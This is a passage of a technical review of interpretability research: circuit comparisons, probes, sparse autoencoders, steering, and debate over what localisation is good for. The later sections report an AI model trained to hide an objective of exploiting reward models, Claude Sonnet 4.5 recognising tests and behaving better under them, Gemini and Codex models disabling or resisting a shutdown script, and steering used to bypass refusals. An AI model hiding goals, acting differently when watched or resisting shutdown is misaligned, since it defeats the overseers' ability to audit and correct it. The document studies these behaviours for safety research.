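Better scoring did not remove the effect of rephrasing. Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue a phrase such as "The book on the table" with a singular verb, and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. The circuits also depended on the pattern in the paper's other two tasks and in Pythia-160M. In one case, they patched a circuit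 from one sentence into another to make plural verbs more likely, but singular verbs became more likely instead. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways.

Researchers tested models trained to have very few non-zero weights, hoping they would use one circuit for all phrasings of a task. As the number of non-zero weights fell, circuits for different phrasings overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The increased overlap may therefore only mean that the models used the same parts for several tasks.

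Faithfulness also varies greatly between individual prompts, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute most of the extreme values to the way it is scored. They score each prompt by |1 − f|, where f is the circuit's change in output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, divided by the model's change. If the model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the score is 10. If the model's change is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, the score is 0.25, although the circuit and the model differ by twice as much. The worst scores typically came from prompts on which the model's output barely changed.

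### Different connections, similar behaviour

Wu, Tonin and Cevher take the lack of overlap as a sign that models use redundant algorithms for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a similar inference by changing only how common the words in a prompt were. In their main task, copying, the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, and has to continue with D. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture of all four. They used ACDC to search for circuits in five Pythia models, with three samples of prompts for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

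| Model | J, same band | J, different bands | Accuracy in own condition | Accuracy in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. This does not show that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words, because each circuit works almost as well on other words as on its own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as a full circuit. Connections that appeared in only one condition were mostly accidents of the search, since about nine in ten of them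 turned up in just one of its three runs.

Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits did equally well on one another's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections found in most of them.

They also needed to show that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, so they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the correct answer was a word copied from the prompt or an entry in a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models relied on attention heads for copying and on MLP layers for the table. In these six, circuits for the two rules had a J of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found by repeated searches on one rule. The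 parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The control makes the main result more convincing, but some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that connections specific to one band improve accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own. But in all five models, adding these connections to those shared by every condition closes the whole gap to the full circuit. The added sets therefore probably included connections that several bands share, which would be expected to help other bands.

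Their interchange test has a similar weakness. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the best results came from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where swapping the whole stream probably transfers a finished answer, however the model computed it.

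The table's averages also hide an asymmetry: in Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. That is consistent with a single shared mechanism, but the smaller circuits must leave out something needed for rare words.

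A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, which also varied how common the words were, found different circuits that transferred well. This doesn't contradict Wu, Tonin and Cevher, who varied the grammar of the sentence, because a model may well treat two constructions differently and still treat rare and common nouns alike. But their argument for redundant algorithms relies mainly on overlap, and the copying experiment shows that low overlap is not enough to establish that the algorithms differ.

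### How to compare two circuits

Overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how large the circuits are. If two circuits each keep a share p of a model's connections, chosen at random, their expected overlap is roughly

J = p / (2 − p)

The circuits in Pythia-70M keep about 31% of its connections, so two random circuits of that size would have a Jaccard overlap (J) of about 0.18. Those in Pythia-1.4B keep 2.8%, which lowers the chance value to 0.014. The observed J between circuits for different bands is 0.763 in the smaller model, about 4 times chance, and 0.366 in the larger one, about 26 times chance. Relative to chance, then, the larger model's circuits are more alike, despite their lower J. Overlap also depends on the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a J of only 0.28 to 0.60 between circuits of the same size from ACDC and EAP-IG.

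High overlap between circuits can also be misleading, because circuits that share a component may still compute different things. Franco and colleagues, discussed by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that an attention head in the name-completion task can carry different signals for different sentence patterns while keeping its general role.

Trying each circuit on the other's prompts is a better comparison, because it tests what the circuits do. It still can't distinguish two formulas for XOR, which agree on every input, so a researcher has to intervene on the intermediate steps to tell them apart. The result also depends on what the researcher leaves intact. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, even those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%. Under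 a test this lenient, almost any two circuits with the same components will look equivalent.

Statistical tests help separate real differences from noise if the comparison is demanding enough. All 75 copying circuits did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, but this is a weak test because randomly chosen connections will rarely form a working path from input to output. A harder test is whether circuits do better on the band they came from. For subject-verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared three bands in three samples. They reassigned the circuits' band labels within each sample in all 6³ = 216 possible ways and counted how often the advantage was as large as the real one. Pythia-410M had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, with a p-value of 1/216, the smallest this test can give with only three samples. The other four models showed no significant advantage, but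 a non-significant result doesn't prove that two circuits are equivalent. In the copying experiment, the tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

Pooling data from several models can also create patterns that none of them has. Across all five Pythia models, a circuit's size as a share of the model correlated at 0.96 with the share of its connections found in every condition. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01.

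Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2024), who found that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. They also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the circuit for the name-completion task fails systematically on certain ordinary inputs.

An average over random prompts can easily miss such failures. If a circuit differs from the model on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time. Adversarial testing searches for those prompts. It can also distinguish circuits that perform equally well on ordinary prompts, such as the two single heads in the max model.

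## What partial localisation has been used for, and how well it worked

People can often use a component to detect or change a behaviour without deciding between rival circuits for that behaviour. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers on locating parts of language models and acting on them, with aims that range from safer answers to faster inference. Some of these uses need almost no understanding of the part. If a layer hardly changes the residual stream, for example, an engineer can try removing it without knowing what it does. But a practical method has to work better, or use fewer resources, than prompting the model and reading its output.

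### Probes as detectors

A probe can raise an alarm when it detects an unwanted property in a model's activations. It takes very little compute to run because the model has already produced those activations, whereas a second language model acting as a judge has to process the whole text.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared probes with judges of this kind. (*Science* published a later version of the study in 2026.) They train a nonlinear predictor f on each layer's activations x and then compute

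M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(x_i) shows which small changes to an activation would alter the prediction most. The top eigenvector of M is the direction in which such changes have the most effect across the dataset. The method projects each layer's activation onto that layer's direction and trains a final classifier on the projections from all layers.

This can find concepts that a linear probe misses. Suppose a concept is present when the first number in an activation is 1 or −1, and absent when it is 0. A linear probe on that number can detect only half of the positive cases without false positives. The predictor f(x) = x₁² detects them all, and M points along the first axis. That direction is unreliable for steering, though, because adding 1 along it introduces the concept when the number is 0 but removes it when the number is −1.

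The table shows how accurately several detectors identified hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. In HaluEval-Wild, the task is instead to sort questions that tend to cause hallucinations into six types. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | HaluEval, question answering | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probes on all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
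| Logistic probe on one layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt | 60.0% | 76.8% | 54.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 65.2% | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

The probes' large lead on question answering is partly due to their training on labelled examples from the same dataset, and they may partly detect differences in length or phrasing. On FAVA, the nonlinear probes beat GPT-4o by only 1.5 points, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points.

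The second column shows results on a new kind of input, because Beaglehole and colleagues reused the directions they had learned from question answering. The logistic probe, which was almost as good as the nonlinear ones on familiar data, did worse here than Llama with a prompt. The probe's score of 71.0% is poor, since another detector that flagged almost nothing scored 67.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy, F1 score and margins of error are identical in the first two columns, which is unlikely for two different datasets, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

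On a broader range of concepts, access to the activations brought a much smaller advantage. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on texts that a language model wrote about 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept. A direction computed as the difference between average activations reached an AUROC of 0.942, and a linear probe reached 0.940. A language model that only read the text reached 0.929, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues point out that the word-counting classifier benefited from regularities in machine-written text. The probes could have used these regularities too.

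#### New inputs and rare events

A detector in use receives inputs unlike its training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New designs improved performance on long inputs, but generalising to other changes, such as conversations with several turns, also required more varied training data.

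When harmful requests are rare, most of a probe's alarms can also be false. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a probe flags 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 950 harmful and 19,980 harmless ones, so more than 95% of its alarms are false. The probe is still useful, mainly because it is cheap to run and leaves a second model only about 2% of the traffic to check. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing probes with a prompted language model in this way gave high accuracy at low cost, and Google has deployed such probes in Gemini.

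#### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

An SAE could in principle make a better detector, because a feature with a clear meaning should be less likely to depend on quirks of the training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, under conditions in which SAEs might help, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and inputs that differed between training and test. SAE-based probes did better than other methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also helped uncover misleading patterns and poor labels in the data, but simpler methods could find similar problems.

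Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on new datasets, including attempts to trick the model into complying. A plain linear probe was almost perfect on familiar and new data. Single SAE features did poorly, and combinations of features fitted the familiar data but generalised noticeably worse than the plain probe. Training the SAE on conversations closed only about half of that gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

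Part of the reason may be that an SAE rewrites an activation h only approximately, as ĥ. A plain probe with weights w computes

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

and a probe on the SAE's features has no access to the second term. Training minimises the average error over all text, so a signal that is rare or weak in ordinary text can end up mostly in that term.

Labels are another reason for the SAE's deficit. In *AxBench*, an SAE feature chosen by its existing label had an AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature using the training examples instead, the AUROC rose to 0.917, so most of the deficit came from picking the wrong feature. But this method needs labelled examples, and the main attraction of an SAE is that it finds features without them.

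### A monitor that worked without a known location

A monitor can work even when researchers cannot find where in the model the behaviour arises. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model 398 multiple-choice questions, and in one version added a hint that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. The model chose that answer on 112 questions, including 48 it had answered correctly without the hint.

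GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor. It read the question, the chain of thought, the model's answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. It was right on all 22 cases in a balanced test, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval starts at 84.6%. A rule that used only the final answer was also right every time, because every changed answer matched the hint and every unchanged one was correct. The test therefore doesn't show that the chain of thought helped. It also relied on the answer key, which wouldn't be available for new questions.

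Li and colleagues tried to locate the hint's influence with seven patching tests, comparing how far patching restored the correct answer's lead in changed cases and in controls. A scan of six layers and 24 token positions found some promising sites in 33 changed cases. But the changed cases no longer showed more restoration than the controls when the researchers patched those sites together, or when they repeated the selection on held-out cases.

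The influence may be spread over many components, but the score also makes it hard to detect. Suppose the hint lowers the correct answer's lead from 3 to −3 in a changed case and from 3 to 2.9 in a control. A patch that adds 3 points in the first case scores 0.5, and one that adds 0.1 in the second scores 1. The control then appears to respond more strongly, even though its lead moved only one-thirtieth as far. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of distortion and don't rule out a compact mechanism.

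Their other experiment had the opposite result. The same model analysed code for security flaws, and probes could detect from its activations whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed how easily someone could exploit the flaw. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers given the same text did about as well. Removing the probe's direction for vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. Yet a jury of three language models, which had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The monitor had to judge whether the analyses were right, which the probe results did not show.

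### Steering compared with prompting

Steering needs access to the activations, while prompting only needs a request in words. *AxBench* compared the two by asking each method to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (c), for following the instruction (r) and for fluency (f), and Wu and colleagues combined them as

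score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

with a score of 0 if any part is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. One that is fluent and full of bridges but ignores the instruction scores 0. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Steering score | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to the activations | 0.741 | – |
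| LoRA, a trained change to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with an existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, and its lead was greater in the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, which follows instructions better, but the difference between averages stayed at 0.24.

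The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst steering methods. Detection and steering performance can differ partly because a probe's weights also correct for noise. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is something unrelated. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly, but the concept affects only the first number. Steering by α along (1, −1) gives (s + n + α, n − α), which raises s by 2α and lowers n by α. If n averages out across the examples, the difference between average activations with and without the concept points along (1, 0), and steering in that direction changes only s.

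Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels made SAEs look worse than they are. They relabelled features for Gemma-2-9B using Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". A feature received a tag if it fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. For a tag on 1% of posts, their matching score penalises each false alarm about ten times as much as a miss. On several Stack Exchange forums, the relabelled features steered worse than prompting but about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored around 0.6 on this model.

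This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the original average suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of features and tags for each forum, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts from an existing list. Prompting also improved with the new tags, probably because they were simpler. Features nearly matched prompting on the concept score, so most of the gap came from the scores for following instructions and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products.

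Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found the same trade-off on a simpler task. They tried to make four models mention ten topics, such as coffee or chess, in answers to open-ended prompts. The best interpretability method was the logit lens. It converts an activation into scores for words, raises the score of the chosen word, and converts the result back. This method avoids the labelling problem because each of its features is already a word. But interventions often made the text less coherent, and overall they did worse than prompting.

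Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when a model would refuse the prompt. Beaglehole and colleagues combined directions for harmfulness and Shakespearean English to make Llama produce social security numbers in that style. They needed as few as 64 labelled prompts to find a concept's direction. An attacker who can alter a model's activations could use the same method to bypass refusals.

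### Traits of character

Chen, Arditi and colleagues used directions for both detection and control in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Given a description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a language model writes one set of instructions that encourages the trait and another that discourages it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on answers given under each set. They studied sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to hallucinate in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

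The projection of the model's activations onto the vector just before it began its answer correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Much of this correlation came from differences between instructions that openly encouraged a trait and those that did not, and a reader could have made a similar prediction in those cases from the instructions alone. The correlation was weaker among answers to the same instruction, so the vector is less suited to subtle changes.

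Chen and colleagues also used the vectors in fine-tuning, which can give a model traits that its developers did not want. Subtracting the vector afterwards reduced the trait but also lowered general ability. Adding the vector during training worked better and preserved more of that ability. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training does less to build it into the weights, and the model does not show it once the steering stops. The researchers could also use the vectors and the model's activations to identify training examples likely to produce a trait, including some that a language model judging the text had missed.

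### How much steering costs

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that, for some behaviours, this happened on almost half of all inputs.

Steering can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with its target. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured this for four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, steering both towards and away from each behaviour, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect among those that lowered accuracy by no more than a fixed amount on each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school science and common sense. Raj then tested that strength on new questions.

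| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that still met both conditions on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The effects of steering on behaviour carried over to new questions. Across all the chosen settings, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Most failures came from the benchmarks.

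Some of the failures at the limit of 1 percentage point may be due to statistical uncertainty. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes 6% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Measured accuracy stays the same, but the interval for the change in accuracy extends more than 1 point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj accepts that the strictest limit is sensitive to this uncertainty.

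Other abilities declined even when losses on three benchmarks stayed within the limit. With a permitted loss of 3 points, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average. Each of the 56 combinations was tested on only 64 of these problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 combinations. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text, rose by 6.6%.

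The benefits also carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free text, where a judge model scored each behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, so someone who had tested that setting only on multiple-choice questions would have made the model worse. In Llama 3.1, steering also sometimes caused answers that never ended, which a multiple-choice test can't reveal. Raj excluded the prompts where this happened before the judge scored the rest.

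### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks, Rager and colleagues used SAE features to remove something from a model, whereas steering usually adds something. Their method, SHIFT, comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which also presented the circuit for numbered lists. It is meant for cases where a classifier has learned to rely on the wrong cue and the developer has no data that would correct it.

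Their classifier reads the activations of Pythia-70M on a short biography and decides whether the person is a nurse or a professor. In the training data every nurse is a woman and every professor a man, so gender predicts the label as well as profession does. SHIFT then works in four steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each SAE feature affects the classifier's output, and keep those with the largest effects.
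2. Have a person inspect the texts on which each of these features fires, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

In this case the first step found 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, many because they responded to gender. They tested the result on balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. Let P be the share of people whose profession the classifier gets right, and G the share whose gender its answer matches, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. Its accuracy on male nurses and female professors, the people who don't fit the training pattern, is then

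accuracy = P − G + ½

| Classifier | Profession correct (P) | Answer matches gender (G) | Male nurses and female professors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% |
| After deleting random features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.3% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% |

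Before SHIFT, the classifier misclassified about three quarters of the people who did not fit the pattern. After SHIFT and retraining, it did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data included no male nurses. Deleting random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, deletion alone raised P only to 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 95.0%.

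SHIFT works without explaining how the classifier recognises a nurse. A person only has to identify which features concern gender, and the labels don't need to be precise for that, because "female pronouns" and "stories about women" lead to the same decision. The test on balanced data checks those decisions together. A developer who really lacked balanced data could not run that test, and would have to trust that no remaining feature carried information about gender under another label.

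The comparison also leaves out the simple method of deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, which needs no access to the model's internals. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who created the dataset in 2019, found that differences between men and women remained after they removed such words. SHIFT may therefore have an advantage where gender shows in subtler ways, but the experiment does not measure how large that advantage is.

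### Looking for a planted objective

Someone using SHIFT already suspects a particular cue, whereas auditors have to find out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. It had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, which it did not reveal when asked.

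Four teams who did not know about the model's objective had three days to find the problem. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not discover it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped investigators connect odd answers with their source. An investigator could take a feature that was active on a suspicious answer and look up other texts that activated it, some of which discussed the flaws of reward models. The feature's label doesn't need to be very precise for this, because the investigator only uses the feature to decide where to look next and can check the lead in the documents or by talking to the model.

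The difference between the teams does not show how much the SAEs contributed. The successful teams also had the training data, and searching it for unusual documents could lead to the same discovery. With only four teams, skill and luck matter too. A fairer comparison would give one team the data without the internals and another team the reverse.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared auditing tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing the regulation of AI, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model. The most effective of these used another language model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did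 not help the agent reach the right conclusion.

Developers now report features in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes training episodes in which the model worked out one answer to a maths problem but kept writing another. SAE features that Anthropic associates with panic and frustration were active during some of these episodes. Such features can help investigators find similar cases among many transcripts. However, the model's written reasoning in these episodes can sound distressed, so a feature that responds only to distressed wording would also be active. To support a claim about the model's internal state, the feature would have to predict something about the model's behaviour that a reader of the same transcript could not.

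## How much of the mechanism a given use requires

Researchers used SHIFT to remove a gender cue from a classifier without working out how the classifier recognises a nurse, and Google runs probes on Gemini without a full account of how the model processes a request. Researchers disagree about whether such partial understanding is enough. Some want to judge interpretability methods by these kinds of results alone. Some critics want better evidence that a success will carry over to new situations, and others want complete explanations because partial ones can't rule out rare failures.

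### Judging methods by results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, sets out the pragmatic position. The team used to aim at reverse-engineering whole networks. It now recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems and choosing a proxy task, a problem on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress towards that goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and building complicated ones only if those fail.

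The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%, although they had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

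Google DeepMind's own work on SAEs is a negative example, because the team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. It didn't know what a given error implied for any practical use. The team says it learned far more from tasks such as classifying new kinds of input, where SAEs mostly disappointed. It also gives reasons to doubt that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a large model: SAEs still leave a substantial error, models compensate for ablated parts, and much of what modern models do happens over long stretches of sampled text and calls to other software. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but it would also judge that work by what people can do with the results.

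A proxy task can also test understanding. Someone who thinks they know why a model deceives users can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception, then try that change.

One commenter objected that this style of planning steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, also argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that use fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever beats them, whether or not it explains anything. Google DeepMind agrees that curiosity should guide part of the field, but thinks most researchers already lean that way.

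### When success carries over

Joshi and colleagues object on different grounds. In their view, success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if the evidence rules out other ways of succeeding on the proxy that would fail on the goal. As an example of this risk, Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that lies strategically.

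Similarly, many steering directions in the Sonnet audit completely stopped the model from remarking that it was being tested but didn't make it more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario, according to Google DeepMind. The model's silence about being tested was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. An increase in misbehaviour can also mislead, because the direction that causes it may contain something related to misbehaviour itself. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened with Sonnet, but Feng and colleagues found a comparable overlap with refusal in QwQ-32B. The audit gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%, but it is much less certain that the 8% accurately estimates what the model would do if it believed nobody was testing it.

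Google DeepMind also describes fixing a model's behaviour without any localisation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's reasoning, suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority. Gemini then complied every time. But when researchers at Palisade tried the same clarification on some of OpenAI's Codex models, those models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

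Joshi and colleagues want researchers to ask whether their evidence identifies what they are claiming. It does if every explanation that fits the evidence agrees on that claim, even if the explanations differ in other ways. Their example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If the concepts vary separately across the pairs, the method provably recovers each one, apart from its order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it cannot separate them, however much data it has. The same test can guide which data to collect. For a probe that may have learned "mentions a weapon" instead of "harmful", the useful examples are harmless requests that mention weapons and harmful ones that don't.

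Joshi and colleagues also say that a lack of identification explains why SAE probes fail on new kinds of data and makes the failure predictable. This is less convincing, because a plain linear probe has no guarantee of identification either, yet it did better on new data than the SAE probes in Google DeepMind's tests. A method without identification may fail, but we can't predict which methods will from that alone. Where possible, testing on different inputs, which Google DeepMind also recommends, is a more direct check. The theory is more useful for inputs that can't be tested in advance, provided its assumptions hold for them.

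### A survey of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often papers claim more than their methods support. They rated the method behind each claim and the claim's wording separately on Pearl's three levels, counting "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. If a paper trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept, its claim is therefore two levels above its method.

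In 53.5% of claims, the wording was at a higher level than the method supported (95% confidence interval roughly 44 to 63%). The gap was one level in 41.1% of claims and two levels in 12.4%. On average, 64% of the claims in a circuit discovery paper had such a gap, compared with 35% in an applied paper. This difference gives the pragmatic position a little support, because someone who reports only how well a monitor works has less opportunity to overstate what the monitor shows about the model. However, the survey included only seven applied papers.

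The result depends heavily on how one reads a few verbs. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can read the information, and the survey scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". Excluding 12 claims that were too strong only because of such conventional wording lowers the figure to 47.0%. The papers were also not a random sample, and the survey relied mostly on language models. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and graded the claims, then seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, graded them independently. The seven models' agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

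About half of the claims can be read as stronger than their evidence. This finding is about how the claims are worded, and Joshi and colleagues explicitly warn against citing it as evidence that the results themselves are untrustworthy.

### What classification, steering and editing need

Joshi and colleagues accept that not every use needs the same degree of identification. They propose a minimum for each of three tasks.

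| Task | What the method has to recover | What may stay mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying inputs | The variables up to any reversible linear mixture (plus a constant) | All of them |
| Steering | The group of directions that belongs to the concept | Directions within the group |
| Editing knowledge | Each variable separately | Nothing |

Suppose that a model's activations hold two variables, c₁ and c₂, and that a method recovers only the mixtures

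u₁ = c₁ + c₂, u₂ = c₁ − c₂

A linear probe on u₁ and u₂ is enough to classify inputs by c₁, because c₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 and the probe can learn that sum. But steering by raising u₁ by 1 while u₂ stays fixed raises both c₁ and c₂ by ½. This is harmless if c₁ is polite wording and c₂ is a polite tone, since both belong to politeness, but not if c₂ is agreement with whatever the user says. If c₁ and c₂ hold the locations of two different landmarks, an edit to u₁ moves both, so editing only one location requires separate access to c₁ and c₂.

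The scheme is a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues list the true minimum for each task as an open question. For classification, the condition guarantees that a good boundary exists, but not that training will find it. For editing, the requirement looks too strict if the aim is only to insert a new answer, because Hase and colleagues did that successfully in layers that showed no sign of storing the old one. The requirement makes more sense for edits that must leave neighbouring facts unchanged.

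### What a guarantee would take

The case for complete accounts comes from a more demanding use, certification, which establishes that a behaviour cannot occur on any input in a specified range. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. Locating a component and changing it with a predictable effect are only the first steps towards certification.

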